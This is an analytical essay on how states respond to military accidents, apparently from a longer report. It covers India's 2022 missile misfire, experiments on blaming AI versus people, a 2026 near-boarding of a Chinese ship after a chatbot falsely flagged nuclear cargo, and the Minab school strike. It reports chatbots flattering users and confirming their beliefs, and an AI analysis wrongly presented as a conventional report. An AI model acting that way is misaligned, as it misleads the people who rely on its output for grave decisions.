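Calling the missile "unarmed" may make the accident sound safer than it was. Bloomberg's sources said the missile "didn't arm itself" because it failed to reach its intended destination, which suggests it may have carried a warhead. The Indian Air Force called it a "combat missile" in court. Pakistan could not have known from its radar that nothing would explode, and an unnamed Pakistani official told Reuters that the BrahMos could carry nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence that it could.

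It also helped that a ceasefire renewed in February 2021 was holding, Pakistan was more concerned with its Afghan border, and India was watching China. Pakistani officers said they had not tried to shoot the missile down because their peacetime measures differ from those for wartime. Pakistan still chose restraint after the impact. A government that wanted a confrontation could have presented the missile as an attack.

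### Changing one condition at a time

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the circumstances mattered. Suppose that in a calm period Pakistan thinks a lone Indian missile has a 5% chance of being a deliberate attack, and that an accidental launch is ten times as likely as an attack to end with the missile landing harmlessly in open country. After such a landing, Pakistan's estimate of a deliberate attack falls to about 0.5%.

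In a crisis like that of 2019, when a suicide bombing in Kashmir led to Indian air strikes and a dogfight, Pakistan might start with a 50% estimate that the missile was an attack. The same harmless impact would lower that estimate to about 9%, which may still be too high for a government that fears a second missile. If the missile instead hit an air base in a calm period, and that result were ten times as likely in an attack as in an accident, the estimate would rise from 5% to about 34%. If it hit an air base during a crisis, the estimate would rise from 50% to 91%.

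If the missile had killed people, Pakistan's leaders would have been under pressure to retaliate before they knew what had happened. The deaths would not necessarily have revealed India's intentions, since accidents can also kill, so a prompt call from India would have been most valuable in that case. After the actual launch, a prompt call might have spared Pakistan some of the alert, but probably not all of it, because the bases stayed on alert for days after India's public admission.

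In 2022 the Indian Air Force could in principle have read the missile's planned route from its own records and told Pakistan where it was heading. If the missile had instead been an autonomous weapon, with AI software aboard choosing its course and target after launch, an honest officer could only have warned that a missile was in the air and that India did not know where it would go.

A missile with software that finds its own targets might also have hit something more important. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the real missile had a wartime route loaded but no final target, which would explain why it came down away from any important site. Software working as designed would have searched for a target, perhaps a radar station or a parked aircraft, and the better it worked, the more the accident would have looked like a planned attack.

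India would also have had to explain both why the missile was launched and why it went where it did. The 16 witnesses could have helped explain the launch, but none would have known why the software steered the missile towards Pakistan. Unless the missile had transmitted its data to India, the only record of that decision would have been in the wreckage, which Pakistan held. India would then have needed a joint investigation to find out for itself what had happened, but it would also have had more to lose from one, because Pakistan could have studied the software.

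India would also have found it harder to show that it had fixed the problem if AI software had caused the error. The Air Force changed its procedures for handling missiles in April 2022, according to The Tribune, and could point to the dismissal of three officers. New rules for launch crews would not have fixed faulty software, and every missile with the same version might have made the same error. India might have had to withdraw them all until its engineers understood the fault. It would also have had to tell Pakistanis that software had directed the missile into their country, and they might have reacted differently than they did to human error.

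## Experiments on how people respond when a machine is blamed

Experiments on American professionals suggest that when a government blames a machine for an accident, the victim may resent the whole government for choosing to arm the machine, at least when people have died. Blaming a machine might instead calm the victim, because a machine has no hostile intent. If software had caused India's accidental missile launch of 2022, India would have had to decide whether to say so, and it isn't obvious how Pakistan would have reacted.

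### Accidents involving a rival's AI

The most direct evidence comes from two survey experiments, in which researchers give people different versions of a story and compare their answers. In *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) presented US national security experts with hypothetical crises between states. In one, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon was AI-enabled than when only humans operated it.

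That establishes the direction of the effect, but its size matters at least as much to a government deciding what to admit. The government could tolerate a slightly angrier diplomatic protest, but not an air strike in place of a protest.

In its account of this research, Just Security suggests that experts may be less forgiving of a machine because retaliation comes mostly from a desire to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". It also argues that complex AI systems blur responsibility, because operators, regulators and designers merge into one collective agent that is hard to hold to account. On this view, when software is at fault, the victim has no careless officer to be angry with, only the government that deployed the software.

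The motive is plausible, but experts might also prefer retaliation for other reasons. They might want to prevent a repeat, because a software fault may affect every copy of the weapon. Or they might suspect that "our AI malfunctioned" is an excuse for a deliberate attack.

These motives call for different remedies. A victim who wants to prevent a repeat might accept the withdrawal of the weapon, while one who suspects a lie needs to see records. Neither remedy may satisfy a victim who wants to punish the decision to delegate to software, since proof that the software acted alone would confirm the complaint.

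Public opinion research gives some support to the preventive motive. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, reports that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on whether people believe these weapons make more errors than human-operated ones. But the experiment measured attitudes to the weapons, which may differ from what the same people would want after such a weapon had killed their compatriots.

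Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the intelligence. So if a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops, and the Americans were relying on their own AI to work out what had happened, the experts would be less forgiving because the weapon used AI, but also more hesitant to act on an AI's analysis.

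The Patriot crews of 2003 were quicker to trust their computer, but an expert answering a survey has no missile coming at them.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) also studied how people respond when their own side loses a machine. Lin-Greenberg randomly split 28 people with military experience into seven teams of three to five. Each team played a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

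The scenario involved two fictional countries, so that officers could talk without revealing classified information. Katunia, which was in a territorial dispute with the US ally Dakastan, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator, a remotely piloted drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died.

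All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, while none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35. That is suggestive, but Lin-Greenberg says there were too few games for statistical inference and treats the players' discussions as the main evidence.

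Those discussions differed a lot in tone. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, including one about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". A colonel whose team had lost a crew said "The gloves are off". Still, both kinds of team talked mostly about preventing further attacks and not looking weak, and less about punishment. The drone teams also worried about their country's reputation, but thought diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force would be enough.

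A follow-up survey of 158 US military officers had the same result. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Deaths therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The officers seem to have considered an attack on a crewed aircraft more serious in itself.

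Lin-Greenberg points to real cases that fit the wargame results. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". These cases are weaker evidence than the wargames because the incidents differed in more than whether a crew was on board.

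Restraint after each loss doesn't necessarily make drones safer overall. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones when they did not expect retaliation. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, which reports a later talk of his, leaders of the country that owns the drones may also start confrontations more readily because they are not risking their own personnel, and the likely result is more frequent but generally less intense conflict.

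### Who died and who decided

The two sets of experiments tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though machines provoked anger in one and restraint in the other. Lin-Greenberg's wargames varied what the victim lost, while the attackers were always human. In the survey experiment on accidents, the rival always caused American deaths, but how it caused them varied. The drones in the wargames were also remotely piloted, so the results don't show how people react to AI.

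| Source | American loss | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | Aircraft and crew of four | Deliberate attack by people | Three of three teams proposed strikes |
| Lin-Greenberg | Remotely piloted drone | Deliberate attack by people | None of four teams proposed strikes |
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | Troops | Accident involving only human operators | Less deserving of retaliation |
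| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | Troops | Accident involving an AI-enabled weapon | More deserving of retaliation |

Both findings could apply to the same vessel. Suppose a navy replaces a crewed patrol boat with an autonomous one. If a rival sinks the boat, the navy has lost only equipment and can let the matter go, which makes an attack safer for the rival. But if the boat sinks a rival's ship by mistake, the rival has lost sailors, and may be angrier and less forgiving than if a human captain had been in command.

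The table leaves out the case where one state's AI-enabled weapon mistakenly destroys another state's drone. I guess the response would be restrained, because the anger over delegation in the survey arose in a case where Americans died. But I am extrapolating from two separate experiments.

### When a person was supervising

Governments often say that a person supervises their military AI, so after an accident they can blame the software, the supervisor or both.

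Research on car crashes suggests that the human supervisor of a machine may attract more of the blame. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) describes crashes in cars where one driver was in control and a second could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When a machine made the driving error and a person failed to correct it, participants gave the person an average blame rating of 73 and the industry behind the machine 57. When the roles were reversed, the person received 78 and the industry 53.

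People still blamed machines. When one driver wrongly intervened and caused a crash that the other would have avoided, the ratings were similarly high, at 84 for the industry if the machine had intervened and 87 for the person if the person had. People blamed the human more than the machine mainly when both had failed.

I doubt that this fully carries over to war. If it did, a state could soften the reaction to its software by stressing that an officer had approved the decision. But observers can blame a driver or a carmaker without blaming the other because they are separate parties, whereas an officer and a targeting program belong to the same armed forces, and the victim would retaliate against those forces in either case. Participants in the crash study were also dividing blame between strangers and had no need to deter another crash.

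Another civilian experiment suggests a way to test the delegation motive. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) randomly assigned participants to stories about an AI program, a robot or a human, and described each as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". It also asked about others who might be liable, such as the manufacturer. A military version could vary the degree of supervision while keeping the accident and the deaths the same. If people want to punish delegation, support for retaliation should rise as supervision falls.

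The answer would matter to governments that advertise automation. War on the Rocks discusses the argument that automating a nuclear threat could make it more believable, because leaders would have less chance to back down. A state might use the same reasoning to threaten automatic fire on any aircraft that enters its airspace. After an accident, it could hardly excuse itself by saying the machine had acted alone, because it had announced in advance that the machine would do so.

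### What a wargame can add

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report from the American research organisation RAND, used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence and escalation. Yuna Wong, the lead author, has run games on military operations and on the dangers of trusting AI too much, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

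In traditional deterrence, people try to understand other people. DefenceTalk's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which reposts RAND's summary, reports that with AI, if each side uses both people and machines, a person may also have to interpret a machine's behaviour, a machine may have to interpret a person's, and two machines may have to interpret each other's. This could go wrong if a human captain fires a warning shot to avoid a fight and the software on the other ship classifies it as an attack. If that software fires back, the captain has to guess whether anybody meant it to.

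One wargame can show that such a chain of events is possible and what confuses players about it, but not how likely it is. To tell whether the machines caused the trouble, other players would have to face the same crisis without them. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios at the operational and strategic levels. They also suggested that past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets could offer insight into how more advanced systems might fail.

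Later work has moved towards comparisons. *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and CSIS varied how much they knew about a rival great power's use of AI. A real government would be in a similar position, since it would seldom know how much AI a rival's forces use.

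The researcher Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, some of whom had no AI, some an AI aid, and some an AI with authority to make decisions. According to Virginia Commonwealth University, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge, but behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis when it was only a tactical aid. This fits the finding that experts are slower to act on AI analysis. Hesitation would give an innocent rival more time to explain itself, but these participants were unsure about their own side's AI, not a foreign machine that had just killed someone.

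Newer work still provides little evidence about apologies. In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a wargame about a crisis over Taiwan in which congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese officers. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an account by one participant, uses the game to illustrate how an AI-enabled defensive system could make a crisis escalate out of control. The scenario is useful, but a government cannot learn from an anecdote about one session whether admitting a malfunction would help.

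### What participants know and a victim would not

None of these participants faced real consequences for their choices. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and compressed timelines may make players more willing to take risks than they would be in a real crisis. This affects how aggressive the teams were overall more than the differences between them, because every team played under the same conditions. The three votes for air strikes are therefore poor evidence of how often Washington would strike after losing a crew, but better evidence that losing a crew makes a strike more likely.

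The participants were also not leaders. The wargame teams drafted options for a commander, and a president might weigh public opinion more heavily. The American samples are another limitation, because the victim of an American accident would be another country. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment from 2026, reports that earlier experiments on such weapons drew almost entirely on US respondents and often used "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Chinese or Iranian officials might be more or less forgiving of software than Americans are.

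Attitudes may change with experience too. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg published their results in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. Horowitz's 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that people often overestimate a technology early on and may later trust it too little. The article is about nuclear risk, but the point could apply here. Officials who have seen AI software fail in ordinary ways might be more willing to believe that a malfunction occurred. They might also be angrier at a government that knew about those failures and used the software in weapons anyway.

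The most serious gap is that the experts judging AI and human error knew from the scenario that the deaths were accidental, whereas a real victim state would know only that a foreign weapon had killed its people. According to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, states see both technical failures and intended uses as actions by military platforms, and may retaliate against either.

Suppose a government's desire to retaliate is 10 after a deliberate attack, 3 after a human accident and 5 after an AI accident. These numbers are invented, but their order follows the survey. If the government is certain that the event was an accident, blaming AI instead of human error raises the score from 3 to 5. If it still sees a 40% chance of a deliberate attack, weighting the scores by their probabilities gives 5.8 when human error is blamed and 7 when AI is blamed. To bring the second figure down to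 5.8, the state at fault would need evidence strong enough to cut the suspicion from 40% to 16%.

Blaming a machine could still be the better choice if it made the claim of an accident much easier to believe. Any advantage to blaming a person also gives a dishonest state a reason to invent a careless officer, and a victim that anticipates this will trust claims of human error less.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving participants the information an attacked country would have, such as a radar track, a casualty count and a statement from the rival government. Some would read only a denial, while others would read an apology, a claim that software had failed, or an announcement that the rival had grounded the weapon. Researchers would then ask separately whether participants believed the event was an accident and whether they wanted to retaliate. If the software explanation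 made participants more likely to believe the event was an accident but no less eager to retaliate, they would be objecting to the rival's choice to delegate to software, and better evidence of a malfunction would not calm them.

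## The Chinese cargo ship that US forces nearly boarded in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst had written in an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, relying on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the error when armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

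The first error here came from a chatbot, which is AI in the narrow sense of machine learning, unlike the errors behind the loss of Flight 655 or India's missile launch. But a human analyst chose to ask the chatbot, believed its answer and sent it on. In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment, experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence. The officers planning this operation apparently did not know that the analyst had used AI, so they did not have that reason to hesitate.

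### How the claim lost its origin

Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to Gulf News' *False AI intel on nuclear cargo pushed US to brink of clash*, a Special Operations Command analyst then asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this result into a standard intelligence report, which went out through military channels.

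Neither the report nor the chat is public, but an invented example can show what information may have been lost. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use. The chatbot finds on a public website that the buyer once supplied a research institute, and finds the institute's name in an intercepted message. It answers that the ship is carrying enrichment equipment. Someone who reads only the answer cannot tell that the manifest listed just pumps and that the chatbot inferred their purpose. The analyst could ask the chatbot for its reasons, but it generates those in the same way as any other text, so they may not match what produced the answer.

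Mixing sources can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Say a commander initially puts the chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components at 1%. A manifest entry that is ten times as likely to appear if the ship is carrying them than if it isn't raises this to about 9%. An independent intercept of the same strength would then raise it to about 50%. But if the chatbot interpreted an ambiguous intercept as nuclear only because of the manifest entry, the intercept adds almost nothing, and the chance is still close to 9%. The commander would have to see the two pieces of evidence separately to know which figure to use.

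The standard format then hid the chatbot's part in the claim. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes it as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Their trust makes sense when an analyst has to weigh the sources before filling in the template, but software can fill it in without anyone weighing them. The template would have hidden the chatbot's role even if the analyst had typed in the answer by hand, but typing it would have been another chance to ask what supported each sentence.

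As the report circulated, its readers had less and less reason to ask where it came from. Planners needed the ship's position, and the boarding team needed to know what to look for. In the strike on a school in Minab earlier in the war, the military made the opposite mistake and missed an analyst's correct note about the building, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

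Research described by Defense One (2026) may help explain why the analyst accepted the answer. Researchers at Wharton found that people who use large language models, the software behind chatbots, check the results less and less, and even rely on results they know are wrong. A Princeton paper found that chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users gives them false confidence in what they already believe. An analyst who asked whether the cargo could be nuclear equipment might therefore have got a "yes" too easily, though the analyst's question is not public. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*.

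### What is known, and from whom

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's text, which shows how many sources gave each detail. Four unnamed sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them described the boarding party, and one of those two and another source described the aircraft. A single source supplied the two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war".

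Other outlets made this less clear when they retold it. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attribute the two phrases to different people, which makes them look better supported. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged 'nuclear' cargo* reports that the supposed components were bound for Iran, whereas The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. The source of a claim can get lost in news coverage much as it can in intelligence reports.

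CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may matter little for accuracy. It matters more for secrecy, because an analyst who pasted intercepts into a public chatbot would have exposed them. Ynet reports that the system drew the intercepts from government databases, which would suggest it ran on a government network. But The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed the classified material into the chatbot.

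It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented an item that was not on the manifest or misjudged what a real item was for. Anyone who compared the report with the manifest would quickly spot an invented item, but it might take an engineer who knew the equipment to spot a misjudgement.

The accounts also don't explain why officials took a closer look, though the Indian Express credits more experienced analysts. A routine check before every boarding may have caught the error, in which case the safeguards worked, though very late. But if one person happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through, and one source told CNN that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The pace of the work makes it plausible that officials caught the error by luck. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that large language models had raised the capacity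 of the US military's Maven Smart System from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. She thinks this speed is eroding the military's ability to cross-check.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and that it remained committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The official neither confirmed nor denied the near miss and mentioned no change in procedure.

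The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already require systems to be traceable, but Schuler reports that no single standard exists for verifying AI output. If the Pentagon required a label on every report prepared with AI, the label might soon be so common that readers would ignore it, since more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's generative AI platform within five months, according to TechRadar. A more helpful label would state whether AI had only formatted the text or had also drawn the conclusion, and would link to the manifest entry and the intercept. That would take analysts longer, and some intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI has put analysts under pressure to work faster.

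### The first hour after a boarding

If nobody had looked closely and the boarding had gone ahead, a significant diplomatic incident would have been almost certain, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. War seems much less likely than the source's phrase suggests, unless somebody had died on deck.

In the first hour, US officials would probably still have believed the report. A quick search would not have disproved it, because a cargo ship can carry thousands of containers. Officials might then have announced that China was shipping parts for nuclear weapons, adding a false accusation to an unjustified boarding. Adm. Crowe made a similar mistake in 1988 when he repeated the *Vincennes* crew's account.

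A more careful message could have stayed true whatever investigators found later. After a boarding, Washington could have told Beijing that US forces had acted on orders, because of intelligence about the ship's cargo that officials were now checking, and that the crew was safe. If true, it could have added that no other Chinese ship was a target. This would not have exposed an intelligence source, but it would have left Beijing's main question, why the United States had boarded the ship, largely unanswered. Washington would also have needed a reliable way to deliver the message. The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents within days of CNN's story, though the official accounts do not link the announcement to the story.

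After discovering the error, the United States could have released the ship, withdrawn its aircraft and offered compensation. A government that still wanted the cargo would be reluctant to let the ship go unsearched, so these steps would have been fairly strong evidence that the operation was over, but much weaker evidence that American commanders had honestly believed the report. The United States would have had to disclose some of its files to establish that.

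| What Washington would need to prove | Records that could prove it | What those records might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence about the manifest was real | How the command in Hawaii obtained it | An informant in a port, or access to a company's computers |
| The chatbot misidentified the cargo | The analyst's questions, the answers and the material behind them | Which communications the United States can intercept and read |
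| Commanders believed the report | Messages and orders before the boarding | How much evidence US forces require before they board a ship |
| Nobody had asked for a pretext | The analyst's instructions and earlier reports on Chinese ships | Which ships the United States watches, and why |

China could have checked part of the story by asking the exporters what they had loaded. If the cargo was harmless, China would have learned that the report was false, but not whether anyone in Washington had believed it. CNN could not determine whether the cargo posed some other kind of threat. If it did, Beijing would have had more reason to suspect a pretext.

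The chat log would have been the most direct evidence of the chatbot's error, but it might also have contained the intercepts. If officials blacked those out, Beijing could not judge whether the chatbot had made a strange mistake or had reasonably interpreted suspicious messages. Even a complete log would not prove that the mistake was honest, because a government seeking a pretext could ask a chatbot leading questions until it got the answer it wanted, then share only the genuine log of that last session.

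If a shipping company learned that the United States was reading its messages, it could probably change its encryption much faster than the Soviet air defence forces could have changed their procedures in 1983. Green and Long's reasoning would therefore favour keeping these intercepts secret, even if that made the apology less convincing.

### A deliberate act with a false premise

The boarding would have been planned, unlike India's missile launch of 2022, because commanders would have ordered it and the boarding team would have followed their orders.

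The *Vincennes* is a closer comparison, since Capt. Rogers also gave a deliberate order based on false information. But he meant to shoot down an F-14 and hit an airliner, so the United States could truthfully deny that it had meant to attack the airliner. In 2026, US forces would have boarded the ship they meant to board, so Washington could have explained what went wrong but could not have claimed that the boarding was unintended.

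Beijing would therefore have learned little by asking whether the boarding was planned, because an honest mistake and an invented pretext would both have involved an order, aircraft and a trained boarding party. Beijing would have needed to know whether the people who gave the order believed the reason for it, which neither radar tracks nor wreckage could have shown.

Beijing might instead have suspected Washington of using a nuclear scare to frighten merchant ships away. SAN's *China exploiting Iran war to gain global advantage, report warns* mentions that the United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran during the war, though the near miss has no public date and may have come before the blockade. Chinese officials would also have remembered 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection found none,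 and Washington refused to apologise. The case shows that intelligence agencies can be wrong about a ship's cargo without AI, and it would have made Beijing less patient with a second such mistake.

Proof of the chatbot's role would have supported the claim that US commanders were sincere, but it would also have shown that they sent armed personnel to board a foreign ship without checking the main reason for doing so. Beijing could have accepted that nobody had lied and still found the mistake inexcusable.

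## The strike on the Minab school, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. This was the deadliest reported strike of the war. American intelligence still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military, and nobody caught the error before the strike. AI-enabled software helped officers prepare the strike quickly, but the information had been out of date for years because people had not updated it.

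The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), written by Bloomberg reporters and published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies mainly on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who said they were limited in what they could share. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report, so outsiders cannot check the officials' account against it.

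Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months identifying the victims. It named 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Early American reports gave at least 165 (The Public's Radio) and at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The 157 figure is the firmest because it counts only people Airwars could name. It may miss some victims, because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, and families feared punishment for speaking.

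### How a school stayed on the target list

The building once belonged to the neighbouring IRGC base. Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press (AP). Commercial satellite images show separate walls and entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. That database kept listing the site as an IRGC facility. This is the sort of "stovepipe" Feinberg complained about in his October memo. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees two of the databases involved, MIDB and MARS, and a planned transition between them is running late. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the agency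 did not address them directly, according to The Decoder.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. But the commercial image from 2018 shows a playground, which should also have been visible in an image taken a year later. The staff may have had a less detailed image, or looked at a detailed one without expecting to see a school.

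Reviewers had another chance to catch the mistake shortly before the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual US process for fixed targets. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who saw only a current picture of a walled compound, labeled "IRGC" in the database, would have had little reason to ask.

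The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. That pace made outdated data more dangerous. If 0.5% of the entries on a target list are out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets a day would hit a wrong one every other day, while one that strikes 1,000 would hit five a day and have less time to check each target.

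Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he reduced them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and officials blamed the lack of one partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to leave the team out of planning. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the AP that the cuts also stopped the centre from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

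The cuts removed a chance to catch the error but did not create it. The wrong classification had gone uncorrected during the years when the teams were larger, and Bryant said the no-strike list was already out of date when he worked there. Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised questions about the site.

### Where the Maven Smart System came in

The Maven Smart System is the main software platform from Project Maven. Palantir built this decision-support system, which puts intelligence and strike planning on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. The platform collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. A user selects one, and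 a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

Large language models let users question all this material in ordinary English. In early 2026 the model was Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, which quickly scanned and summarised relevant documents, according to Albergotti. Claude was only part of Maven, as Defense One (2026) points out, though some early speculation about Minab treated it as the targeting system. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know if or how the military had used the company's software in the strike.

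The Minab site was a fixed building already listed in the database, so staff did not need a computer-vision model to find it. They entered it into Maven with other candidates, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists and checking how each target served the operation's goals used to take hours, but before the attack on Iran, much of this work took several minutes.

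The available reporting does not establish that AI chose the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes, although many people suspected it at once. The strongest support for the suspicion is in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which calls AI's role unclear but reports, from a preliminary Central Command assessment, that the school had ended up on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. Even if software assembled that list, it relied on a classification that people had made and failed to correct. Software may also have raised the site's priority, but nobody has published the ranking or explained how Maven produced it.

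There is better evidence that people relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. Officials in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contracts.

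Palantir's reply addresses the contract but doesn't contradict the officials, because software can do what its contract requires while its users believe it does more. This looks like automation bias, though the staff in Tampa may have trusted the absence of a warning, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a warning on the screen.

Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people and old data were to blame, and later evidence has mostly supported them. Their account explains how the false entry got into the process, while the reliance on Maven helps explain why nobody removed it. Albergotti goes too far in calling this an error that AI would be unlikely to make. A program that compared new images with old ones, or searched Iranian business listings, might well have found the school, but one that only read the targeting database would have repeated the mistake.

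### What it would have taken to verify the target

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had failed to do this at Minab, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times, the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not binding, but prosecutors could eventually use it. The Pentagon declined to comment.

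Whether the United States broke this rule depends on what was feasible. Amnesty International and several news organisations quickly confirmed after the strike that the building was a school. They knew which building to look up, while Central Command had more than 1,000 targets to check. But at ten minutes each, basic checks of 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours, about one working day for 20 people. The staff could not safely have typed a secret target list into a public website, but they could have copied map data onto a classified network beforehand.

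The United States also chose the day of the attack and the number of targets. A commander under fire may have only seconds to decide, as the captain of the *Vincennes* believed he did, but nobody was firing missiles from Minab. If the staff had too little time to check 1,000 targets, the administration could have started with fewer or delayed the attack.

### What officials knew and what they said

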